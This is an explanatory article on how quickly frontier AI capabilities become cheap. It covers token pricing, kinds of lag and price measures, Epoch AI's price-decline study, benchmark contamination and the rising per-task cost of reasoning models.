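# How fast frontier AI capabilities reach cheap and free models, and what falling prices say about deployment

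## How AI is priced, who gets which model, and what "lag" means

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, code and other material in response to a request. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well, then training it further to follow instructions. The best-known sellers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). People in the industry call a model at or near the best performance of its day a frontier model. Frontier models usually start out expensive or available to only a few customers. Later, models that cost a small fraction as much, and sometimes free ones, reach similar performance.

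*The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that AI prices are worth tracking because they affect when models become cheap enough to compete with human labor and who gets to use the best ones. But "price" and "delay" each have several meanings, and a claim that is true for one meaning can be false for another.

### Tokens and list prices

Developers charge for text by the token, the unit in which a model processes text. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token is about three-quarters of a word on average, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a 1,500-word article is roughly 2,000 tokens.

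The list price is the published rate per million tokens, and most models have separate rates for input, output and cached input. Input tokens are what the customer sends, such as a question and accompanying documents. Output tokens are what the model generates. Cached input is text the model has already processed, which the provider keeps in reusable form so the customer can send it again at a discount. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list showed GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.40 for cached input.

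Those rates differ because some tokens take more computing than others. A model can process a whole prompt in one pass but must generate its answer one token at a time, as Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. The model can skip most of the work for cached text.

The bill for a request is the number of tokens of each kind times that kind's rate, added together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculated the bill for one request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The request had 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation from the cache (5 cents), 1,000 new input tokens (0.6 cents) and a 1,000-token answer (2.5 cents), for a total of just over 8 cents. If the earlier conversation had been charged at the rate for new text, the request would have cost about 66 cents. The difference matters a great deal for AI agents, because they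 work through long tasks in many steps and resend much of the same history at each one.

Reasoning models are trained to write out long intermediate work before they answer. OpenAI bills the tokens in this work as output, even though it does not show them to customers as answer text. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of what reasoning models cost to run on standard tests, put these tokens' median share of the cost at 94.7%.

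### Four routes to a model

Companies that build AI into their own software use a developer interface, or API, and pay by the token. Individuals and offices more often buy a subscription, with a fixed fee and limits on use. The same model can be sold both ways. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model for subscribers on plans from Pro to Enterprise, and for developers at $8 and $40 per million tokens.

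The free app is the route most relevant to ordinary users, and "free" covers two separate things: which model a person gets, and how much of it. When TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) surveyed the free tier in August, it included web search, file uploads, image creation and some use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI capped most of these and kept its advanced reasoning model for paying customers in ordinary chats. (The free model has changed since.)

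Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the parameters, but some are large. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about new models, describes DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese release with 304 billion parameters in a 167-gigabyte file. Few people own a machine that can run it at a useful speed, so many users rent access from a hosting company, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. Any firm with enough chips can become a host, and competition among hosts pushes prices down. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open models that at least ten hosts were offering, while most closed models had a single seller.

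### Why the same performance gets cheaper

Developers usually sell several models at once. At standard rates, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 for input and $50 for output, GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, a hundredfold range within one generation. Larger models cost more to run because they need more arithmetic and memory for every token, and many tasks don't need them. In the usage data of Demirer and colleagues, programmers use models close to the frontier, while role-play and translation run mostly on much weaker ones.

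Small models also improve, partly because of distillation. A developer collects a large model's answers to many prompts and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model performs better than it would if trained only on ordinary text, and it is still cheap to run. Distillation requires a strong large model to exist first, so it produces a delay.

Mixture-of-experts design lowers the cost of running the large model itself. The developer divides much of the network into blocks, called experts, and adds a small component that picks a few of them for each token. A model with 300 billion parameters might use only 20 billion per token. It still needs memory for all 300 billion, but the arithmetic per token falls to roughly that of a far smaller model.

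Better serving software makes a model cheaper to run without changing what it has learned. Providers process many customers' requests together so that expensive chips sit idle less. They also quantize models, storing each parameter with fewer digits. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, an investor's account of falling prices, Appenzeller (2024) expected the industry to go from 16 bits per parameter to 4. The DeepSeek file above works out to about 4.4 bits per parameter, and at 16 it would take up some 600 gigabytes. Appenzeller also attributes falling prices to better chips and thinner profit margins. Margins are harder to see from outside, and Epoch AI found no clear evidence that they explain the price drops it measured.

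### Three kinds of lag

Access lag is the time between paying users getting a new model generation and free users getting any model from it. Capability lag is the time between the first model reaching a given score on a test and a free, cheap or downloadable model reaching the same score. Release lag is how long a developer has a capability, alone or with chosen partners, before putting it on general sale.

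An invented example shows how much the three lags can differ. A developer finishes a model called Heron 5 in January, gives a few partners early access, and puts it on general sale in March. In April the company's free app switches to Heron 5 Mini. The release lag is two months and the access lag is one, and a headline could fairly report that free users got the new generation within weeks. On a hard science test, however, Heron 5 scores 80 and Heron 5 Mini scores 60. Free users first get a model that scores 80 the following March, when Heron 6 Mini comes out, so the capability lag is a year.

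The one-year lag depends on the score, the starting date and the kind of model used to measure it, and a lag figure means little without them. Counting from January, when the capability first existed, makes the lag fourteen months. On an easier test, where Heron 5 Mini already matches the larger model, it shrinks to one month. And if a hosting company had offered a cheap downloadable model scoring 80 in September, developers would have waited six months, while users of the free app waited twelve.

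### Four kinds of price

List price is the simplest of four price measures, and buyers tend to use it to compare models. Effective price is the average customers pay per million tokens, given the models they choose and the discounts they get. Price at fixed capability is the lowest price of any model that reaches a given score on a benchmark (a standard test). Cost per task is the total bill for completing one job, including failed attempts.

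Effective price and price at fixed capability have already diverged. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers buy access to hundreds of models. The price of performance that was state of the art in 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025. The average price customers paid per token, which the researchers could track only from January 2025, stayed roughly constant because customers kept spending the savings on better models. The two figures cover different periods. OpenRouter's customers also lean towards startups and programming, so other buyers may have behaved differently.

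List price and cost per task can differ just as much, because a model with a low list price may use far more tokens. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of problems. The model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of 252 head-to-head comparisons (21.8%). *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, cites other 2026 research that found such reversals in roughly one in three of 336 comparisons.

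In the study by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both solved the same competition mathematics problem. GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, which comes to 1.4 cents. Gemini 3 Flash generated 12,335 tokens at $3 per million, or 3.7 cents, and nearly all of the extra tokens were hidden reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more over the whole set of tasks.

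Failures add to the bill too. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note for investors, uses this formula:

cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected attempts

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. A model that charges a quarter of a rival's price and uses the same number of tokens per attempt loses its whole cost advantage once it needs four attempts for every one of the rival's. PitchBook points out that a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again, so the real number of attempts is probably higher than 1/p.

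### Two formulas

With two or three list prices per model, any chart of prices over time needs a way to combine them. The commonest has been a blended price that assumes three input tokens for every output token:

blended price = (3 × input price + 1 × output price) ÷ 4

When Microsoft (2023) began selling GPT-4, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, the blended price is $37.50 per million, which Epoch AI uses as GPT-4's starting price.

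The three-to-one ratio is only a convention. Appenzeller averages the two rates, and Chen and colleagues add them. Epoch AI borrowed its ratio from Artificial Analysis, whose *Benchmarking Methodology* now assumes seven cached tokens and two fresh input tokens for each output token, a mix closer to the work of agents. The four conventions give quite different pictures of progress when applied to the same two models. GPT-4 had no cached rate, so its cached tokens count at the full $30 input rate.

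| Convention | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of input and output (Chen and colleagues) | $90.00 | $48.00 | 1.9 times |
| Plain average (Appenzeller) | $45.00 | $24.00 | 1.9 times |
| Three input to one output (Epoch AI) | $37.50 | $16.00 | 2.3 times |
| Seven cached, two input, one output (Artificial Analysis) | $33.00 | $5.88 | 5.6 times |

All four rows compare one frontier model with another, so they leave out how much more the newer model can do. Accounting for that requires the price at a fixed level of capability.

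The second formula turns a fall over any period into a yearly rate:

annual factor = (old price ÷ new price)^(1 ÷ years)

If a price drops from $20 to $2 over two years, it falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year (the square root of 10). If the same drop takes six months, the annual factor is 100 (10 squared). Annual rates calculated from short periods can therefore be very high but may not last a full year, and this caveat applies to Epoch AI's range of 9 to 900 times a year.

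Run backwards, the formula gives a waiting time:

years = log(old price ÷ new price) ÷ log(annual factor)

Suppose a capability costs 50 times what a company could afford to give away. If the cost falls by a factor of 10 each year, the company could offer it for free in about 20 months. If it falls by a factor of 40, that takes about 13 months.

A capability may start to change ordinary people's work before or after the date it becomes cheap. The effects could come earlier because a firm whose programmers save hours a day will pay frontier prices. They could also come much later. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis note in the 2026 journal version of their paper that, outside a few industries, the applications that would turn cheap models into usable products are still at an early stage. They think AI's economic impact will depend heavily on how quickly those products appear and how fast firms reorganize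 work around them, which price lists don't measure.

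## The price of GPT-4's performance, 2023 to 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, its blended price was $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on a hard science test at 12 cents per million tokens. Both prices come from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, a study Epoch AI published in March 2025. Its best-known result is that the price of GPT-4's performance on that test fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across other tests and models, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 per year. The study's full price table is public, so anyone can redo the calculations.

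### How the study works

Epoch AI used six benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and HumanEval tests coding. MATH-500 and the harder MATH level 5 are sets of mathematics problems. Chatbot Arena rates models using votes from people who compare two chatbots' replies, rather than an answer key.

On each benchmark, the researchers set a threshold every time a new model beat all earlier ones. They then went through the models in order of release and kept one only if it reached the threshold and cost less than every earlier model that had done so. That leaves a list of record-low prices for a given score. To get a yearly rate, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

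ln(price) = a − b × years

annual factor = e^b

A straight line on this scale means the price falls by the same factor every year. Each line includes at least four models, and the median price decline across the 21 lines in the table is a factor of 50 per year. Reasoning models are excluded because their price per token is a poor guide to cost.

### GPT-4's science score, model by model

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. GPT-4 scored 33%. Epoch AI had no result for the March 2023 version, so it used the June version's score, since the two did about equally well on other tests. Six models, starting with GPT-4 itself, each set a new record-low price for that score.

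| Release | Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

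The price fell 312-fold in the 1.75 years between the first price and the last, or about 26.5-fold a year. The fitted line, ln(price) = 3.97 − 3.74 × years, gives a decline of about 42-fold a year (e^3.74), which Epoch AI rounds to 40.

The two rates differ because the price did not fall smoothly. It dropped about sixfold in the first year, and in late February 2024 GPT-4's score still cost $6.00. Over the next eleven weeks the price fell to 13 cents. It then barely changed for seven months, until Phi 4 lowered it by one more cent. Because the decline was so uneven, the best-fit straight line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. The line falls about 700-fold over a period in which the actual price fell 312-fold.

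The choice of end date matters even more. Measured end to end, the price fell by a factor of about 133 a year if the data stop in May 2024, but about 21 a year if they run to February 2025, when the study's newest model came out, because no model had undercut Phi 4 by then. The fitted line leaves out those last weeks because it includes only months with a new low price.

### The same model on other tests

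GPT-4's score also serves as a threshold on four other benchmarks, and the rates of price decline differ widely. The table below gives both calculations for each benchmark and the number of months until someone sold a model with the same score for under 20 cents per million tokens, a price cut of nearly 190-fold.

| Test | GPT-4's score | Last record-low price | End to end, per year | Fitted line, per year | Months to under $0.20 |
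|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025, $0.18 | 17 times | 16 times | 23 |
| HumanEval | 67% | Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024, $0.10 | 78 times | 37 times | 16 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Phi 4, December 2024, $0.12 | 26.5 times | 42 times | 14 |
| MATH level 5 | 23% | Phi 4, December 2024, $0.12 | 46 times | 73 times | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 points | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, October 2024, $0.07 | 56 times | 76 times | 14 |

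(For MATH level 5 the clock starts with the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Counting from March would make it 14 months.)

The price fell most slowly on MMLU. In late May 2024, matching GPT-4's score on GPQA, the science test, cost 13 cents with Gemini 1.5 Flash, while matching its MMLU score still cost $2.19 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The likely reason is that GPT-4's GPQA score was easier to match. GPT-4 answered only a third of the GPQA questions correctly, not far above guessing, and cheap models soon did as well. On MMLU it scored 86%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 79%. So a capability that is hard for small models stays expensive for longer than one that is easy for them, even when both first appeared in the same product on the same day.

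The last column is a better guide than the annual rates to how long a frontier capability takes to get cheap. It lists observed waits, which vary by a factor of about two, while the fitted rates vary by a factor of nearly five. The price of GPT-4's level of performance fell to that of a throwaway product in roughly one to two years, depending on the test.

### What the fastest rates rest on

The figure of 900 times a year is for the price of matching GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and which scored 53% on GPQA Diamond. It is based on four models released over seven months: GPT-4o at $7.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 and Phi 4 at $0.12. The price fell 62-fold in that time, and the annual figure assumes that it would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months.

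It also depends on a tie, because Phi 4 made the list by scoring exactly 53%. If it had scored 52%, the study's rules would have excluded it and let in two slightly later models, DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18. The same fit on that list gives a price decline of about 150 times a year. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its scores on this test at around 3 percentage points, so a one-point difference is well within the noise. The figure for GPT-4 is less sensitive to a tie. Claude 3 Haiku tied with GPT-4 at 33%, but removing it only lowers the rate from 42 to 41 times a year.

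The fastest price declines all began after January 2024. When the researchers excluded earlier data, the median decline rose from 50-fold a year to 200-fold, and they concluded that prices had recently begun to fall faster. They were less sure that the fastest declines would persist. One possible reason for caution is that much of the fall in the price of GPT-4's performance came in one burst in the spring of 2024, which may not be repeated.

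A small model may also be better at the tests than at other tasks. Phi 4 is the last model on 9 of the 21 lines, so the results depend heavily on whether its scores reflect its general ability. It equaled GPT-4o in science and beat it on both mathematics tests, by 65% to 48% on the harder one. Chatbot Arena voters rated it lower, above the original GPT-4 but below GPT-4 Turbo. Some of that gap could reflect style, since voters reward pleasant answers as well as correct ones. But one would also expect such a gap from a model whose training leaned towards benchmark-style questions.

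Epoch AI itself noted that developers may train on benchmark questions by accident, or use their knowledge of a test to shape the training, and thought this had become more common since 2024. A year later, its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) added that heavily distilled models seem more brittle in general and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Part of the apparent fall in prices may therefore come from using benchmarks to measure capability.

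In *The Price of Intelligence*, the Oxford economist Zhu (2026) tried to measure how much this matters. Zhu built a price index for January 2025 to July 2026 on a capability scale that combines many benchmarks, ten of which link older models to newer ones. Zhu then looked for benchmarks on which models' results shifted with their release date in a way that their overall ability did not explain, which could happen if the questions had leaked into training data. Six of the nine benchmarks that allowed the test showed this pattern.

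Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under one standard correction for measurement error it shrank the estimated price fall from 53% a year to 30%. Under the method Zhu had committed to in advance, the estimate shrank from 40% to 29%, a change within the margin of error. Benchmarks can therefore rank models correctly and still overstate how much capability a dollar buys.

Even an honest benchmark score measures only part of what makes a model useful. On HumanEval, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model that GPT-4 was meant to surpass, scored 71% to GPT-4's 67%. By the study's rules, GPT-4's coding performance was therefore available for $3.25 three months after GPT-4 came out. But Chatbot Arena's voters rated GPT-3.5 Turbo well below GPT-4, and a programmer who switched to save money would probably have noticed the difference. Epoch AI also notes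 that benchmarks ignore features such as response speed.

In six of the trends, the actual cost of running the tests fell at a similar rate to the price per token, which suggests that any extra tokens cheap models used to earn their scores don't greatly distort the results. The widest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's science score, where the price per token fell by a factor of 400 per year and the cost of the test by a factor of 200. This check did not cover reasoning models.

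### An investor's estimate and a paper on price tiers

Four months before Epoch AI's study, Appenzeller, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a much lower estimate of how fast prices were falling. In November 2021, the cheapest model that could score 42% on MMLU was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later it was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, at 6 cents. That is a thousandfold fall, or 10 times a year. For a score of 83%, which no model reached before GPT-4, the price fell about 62-fold from March 2023, or roughly 12 times a year.

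Appenzeller's firm invests in AI companies, and the post ends by calling this a great time to be an entrepreneur, but its arithmetic holds up. Epoch AI's MMLU trend lines show prices falling by a factor of about 12 a year for GPT-3's score and 16 for GPT-4's. The two sources therefore nearly agree on the same test, and most of the gap between "10 times" and "40 times" comes from the choice of benchmark. Appenzeller also searched only models from OpenAI and Anthropic and Meta's Llama family, which left out the Google and Microsoft models that hold the last price record on four of the five GPT-4 tests. The post is a fair, slightly conservative account of prices up to late 2024. Appenzeller did not promise that the pace would last, since some of its causes, such as storing parameters with fewer digits, can go only so far.

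A later paper, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026), reports a 600-fold decline, from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Both prices are real, but the decline doesn't track a fixed capability, because Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% on MMLU and GPT-3 scored 44%. (The price of GPT-3's own score fell by a factor closer to Appenzeller's thousand.) It doesn't track the price of top models either, because GPT-3 was the best model OpenAI sold and Gemini 2.0 Flash was a budget model. The $0.10 also covers input tokens only. With output tokens blended in, Epoch AI's table lists Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, which would make the fall about 330-fold.

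Du mainly argues that prices fall at different speeds in different tiers. Du sorts models into economy, mid-range and flagship tiers, largely by price, and estimates how long prices in each tier take to halve.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time for the price to halve | Fall per year | Variation that the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.1 years | 1.9 times | 19% |
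| Mid-range | $0.50 to $5 | 1.5 years | 1.6 times | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.6 years | 1.2 times | 3% |

These rates are far smaller than Epoch AI's, but the two are consistent, because a buyer who always wants the flagship pays about the same each year for a better model, while a buyer who wants GPT-4's abilities pays far less. Appenzeller noticed in 2024 that o1, then OpenAI's best model, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

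The tier estimates are weak, however, because release dates explain little of the variation in price, and almost none for flagships (last column). Sorting by price also hides the price declines under study, since a model that gets cheap enough leaves its tier. Du sorts inconsistently too, naming GPT-4 as an example of a flagship but using its $30 input price as the start of the mid-range decline.

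Du's account of timing is more useful. It finds that May 2024 best divides the price history into two periods. That month OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at $5 for input, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. The reported p-value of 0.005 is too low, because Du tried many dates and kept the strongest. But in Epoch AI's data, performance matching GPT-4's science score also first became available for 13 cents that month, so two separately assembled sets of prices point to the same few weeks.

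### Whether the pace has lasted

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (December 2025) summarized the price study as showing a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and suggested that any existing capability would soon be very cheap if the trend held.

Two months later, Epoch AI's February 2026 essay on inference costs gave a lower estimate, with prices falling "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. A footnote describes the March 2025 study as less than ideal evidence because it ignored reasoning models and tasks where a longer answer is worth paying for, and was probably unusually exposed to contaminated benchmarks. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an AI that can rebuild the web interface of a complicated economic model, initially for $50,000. At 10 times a year, that price would fall to $500 in two years. (At 5 times a year, it would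 fall to $2,000.) The essay also suggests that models below some size may be too small to work well as agents, however skillfully developers distill them.

*The Price of Progress* similarly estimates that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's newest estimate, from September 2026, is that the cost of completing a task falls by a factor of 13 a year.

Zhu's estimates are the least encouraging. In addition to the index, Zhu tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, much as Epoch AI did. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by a factor of only about 1.6 a year for models above the January 2025 median. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.3 because the capability scores are uncertain. The broader index did not fall in the first seven months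 of 2026.

Zhu's thresholds and months differ from Epoch AI's, so the slower rate doesn't show that the earlier rates were wrong. Part of the slowdown may be because the cheapest capable models already cost pennies by January 2025, which left little room for prices to fall further. But the choice of rate makes a large difference to any forecast. A 50-fold price drop takes about 13 months if prices fall 40-fold a year, and more than four and a half years if they fall 2.3-fold a year.

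## Why running the best models got dearer while tokens got cheaper

The per-token prices in the last section are a poor guide to the cost of reasoning models. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in late 2024, the number of tokens a model uses has mattered as much as the price of each token.

Suppose a model answers a question in 1,000 output tokens at $30 per million, so the answer costs 3 cents. A later model costs only $3 per million tokens but generates 30,000 of them before it replies, so its answer costs 9 cents. The token price has fallen tenfold, but the number of tokens has risen thirtyfold, so the bill has tripled. If the more expensive answer is right more often, many customers will pay for it.

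*The Price of Progress*, by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measured both trends on real tests. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

### Why answers take more tokens

Running the same model with reasoning switched on and then off shows how many tokens reasoning adds. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports this experiment for Qwen-4B, a small open-weight model. With reasoning, the model got 77.1% of the problems right and used 8,728 tokens on average. Without it, the model got 53.0% right and used 1,943 tokens. Reasoning raised accuracy by 24 percentage points but took 4.5 times as many tokens, or about three times as many per correct answer.

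How much those tokens help depends heavily on the task. In 151 test runs on seven benchmarks, *The Reasoning Tax* divided the accuracy points gained from reasoning by the multiple of tokens used, so a five-point gain at five times the tokens gives an efficiency score of 1. Competition mathematics and coding scored well above 1 on average. A broad knowledge test scored low, because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Reasoning also becomes less efficient as effort rises. Moving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from its "high" to its "extra high" setting added 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and cut its efficiency score from 1.15 to 0.68.

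Weaker models often need more tokens than strong ones, which reduces their price advantage. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, compared with about 111,000 for the others. In *OckBench* (2025), the small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens a problem and got 21.5% right, while a much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 and got 67.5% right. The small model used about 14 times as many tokens per correct answer, so its tokens would have to cost about a fourteenth as much to match the larger model on cost.

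Two models with the same list price can therefore cost very different amounts to run. *RealityBench* (2026), which tests how well models document physical work from images, lists GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at the same $1.20 per million output tokens. Luna used 482 reasoning tokens per item and DeepSeek used 4,903, so the full set of 1,378 items cost $1.18 with Luna and $8.67 with DeepSeek. In a revised version of their study, which covers 12 kinds of task instead of nine, Chen and colleagues found that the model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of comparisons, and in the worst case 28 times more.

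Early reasoning models also cost far more per token. Du calculates that their price fell from 83 times that of ordinary models to 0.51 times (about half) within two quarters, after DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1. The remaining reason for their higher cost was the number of tokens they used. Even in coding agents, where cached input makes up about 90% of the tokens, output accounts for roughly half the bill, according to *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026).

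### The falling cost of a given score

The MIT team priced whole benchmark runs. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test, as published by Epoch AI, by the lowest price any provider was charging at the time, taken from archived Artificial Analysis pages. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and the team added a data point whenever a model's price changed. This gave it 138 points from 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 points from 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs. The team also used a set of practice problems for the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.

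The team then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

ln(cost of the run) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + b₂ × years

annual factor = e^(−b₂)

The b₁ term accounts for better models costing more, so b₂ measures how the cost of reaching the same score changes over time. Transforming the score this way stretches the scale near its ends. A gain from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a gain from 50% to 55%, because the last few points usually take much more computing.

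The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a sensible buyer would not have picked it. For example, if a March model scores 70% for $1, the results exclude a July model that scores 68% for $2 but include one that scores 68% for 50 cents or 75% for $3.

| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval | Data points | Fall per year with every model included |
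|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 | 3.8 times |
| AIME practice problems | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | 13 | 1.6 times |

The "5 to 10 times" in the paper's summary rounds the three main estimates. The software estimate hardly counts as a measurement, because its interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half, and the team says the data are consistent with no progress. This is a serious gap because programmers account for so much of the paying demand for AI. The other intervals are also wide. At the central GPQA rate, a 50-fold drop in cost takes about 28 months, but the interval runs from 19 months to more than four years.

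Including the models that buyers should have avoided reduces the yearly factor by about 30% on GPQA Diamond and 40% on the AIME problems. The team thinks this is because developers also build models for speed or for abilities the benchmark doesn't cover.

The average also combines very different rates of decline across quality levels. The researchers sorted models into bands by GPQA score and tracked the cheapest model in each. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that strong models may benefit more from distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. A simpler reason could be that weak models were already cheap when the data begin, while the top band starts with expensive new models.

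### The rising cost of the best score

The team also tracked the cost of running whichever model had the highest score at each date. That cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. This estimate is rougher than those for the price declines, since the samples of record-setting models contain seven entries for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests. But the increase fits the rise in test budgets. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and a full SWE-bench run on some models now costs thousands of dollars.

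Among models that were good value when they came out, roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond went along with higher spending. A trend fitted to their scores over time showed progress of 1.30 per year on the transformed scale, which fell to 0.68 when the fit also included the cost of each run. At the first rate, a 50% score would become about 79% a year later, and at the second about 66%.

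This is a correlation, and it doesn't hold everywhere. Adding cost to the equation changes nothing among the seven GPQA record-holders, although seven models are too few to settle much. Spending explains much less of the progress on the other two benchmarks. Accounting for it lowers the rate from 1.10 to 0.89 a year on SWE-bench and from 2.6 to 2.2 on the AIME problems. The team suggests this may be because developers improved mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct solutions), which doesn't directly make each token more expensive to produce. On the AIME problems, a model costing 10 cents to run could match what a $1.00 model had achieved only about three months earlier.

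The MIT researchers write that many consumers can use the best models today, but they worry that access may concentrate among people and organizations with large budgets if costs keep rising faster than prices fall.

A higher bill matters less, though, if the model does more work. Ord asks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents are getting more expensive relative to the people they might replace. If each year's agents handle tasks three times as long and cost three times as much, their cost relative to human labor stays the same. The data come from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

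Ord finds moderate evidence that the cost per hour of human-equivalent work is rising exponentially. The calculation divides the budget a model needs to reach its time limit by the length of that limit. This probably overstates the cost, because the budget has to cover the longest tasks the model ever solves, while the limit is an average. GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 a task to reach a limit of one to two hours, yet its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29. Among successful runs near each model's limit, the cost is about 3% of a human's and shows no upward trend across successive models. Counting failures raises the figure noticeably for the early reasoning models, which spend heavily on tasks they don't solve.

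On this evidence, running the best models costs more mostly because they are used for harder tasks. A customer who wants last year's task done doesn't have to pay what it costs to run this year's best models.

### From 43 million tokens to 5 million

Token use grew thirtyfold in the example at the start of this section, but it can also fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached about the same score with about 5 million.

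Epoch AI made this comparison in February 2026 and estimated that GPT-5.2 did the job for roughly a third of what o4-mini cost, after allowing for the difference in token prices. OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, up from $10 for GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. At that price, GPT-5.2's 5 million tokens cost $70, which implies that o4-mini's bill was around $210, or a little under $5 per million tokens. GPT-5.2's tokens were therefore about three times as expensive, but it needed only about a ninth as many.

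Threefold in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the bottom of the MIT range. One pair of models on one test can't establish a rate by itself, but it shows how costs fall when token prices don't. Developers can distill a strong model's reasoning into smaller models or train models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI gives the example of Anthropic, which substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

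Epoch AI was replying to another essay by Ord, which argued that long reasoning creates a lasting burden. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over all their customers, but each use of a reasoning model adds a new cost. Epoch AI accepts that this cost can be significant in the short run but argues that it falls quickly for any particular capability.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

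Forecasting costs requires knowing why they fall, because some of the causes can run out. If sellers are cutting high profit margins, the decline ends when the margins are gone. Better chips and algorithms could keep lowering costs for much longer.

The MIT team separates these causes by looking at open-weight models. Competition among hosts should keep the price of these models near the cost of running them, so a fall in price should mostly reflect technical progress. The same four researchers, including Gundlach and Lynch, set out this reasoning in an earlier analysis of token prices. A reader objected that hosts also charge for speed, which would push prices above the minimum. The researchers agreed that many do, but hoped that using the cheapest host's price for each model would limit the problem.

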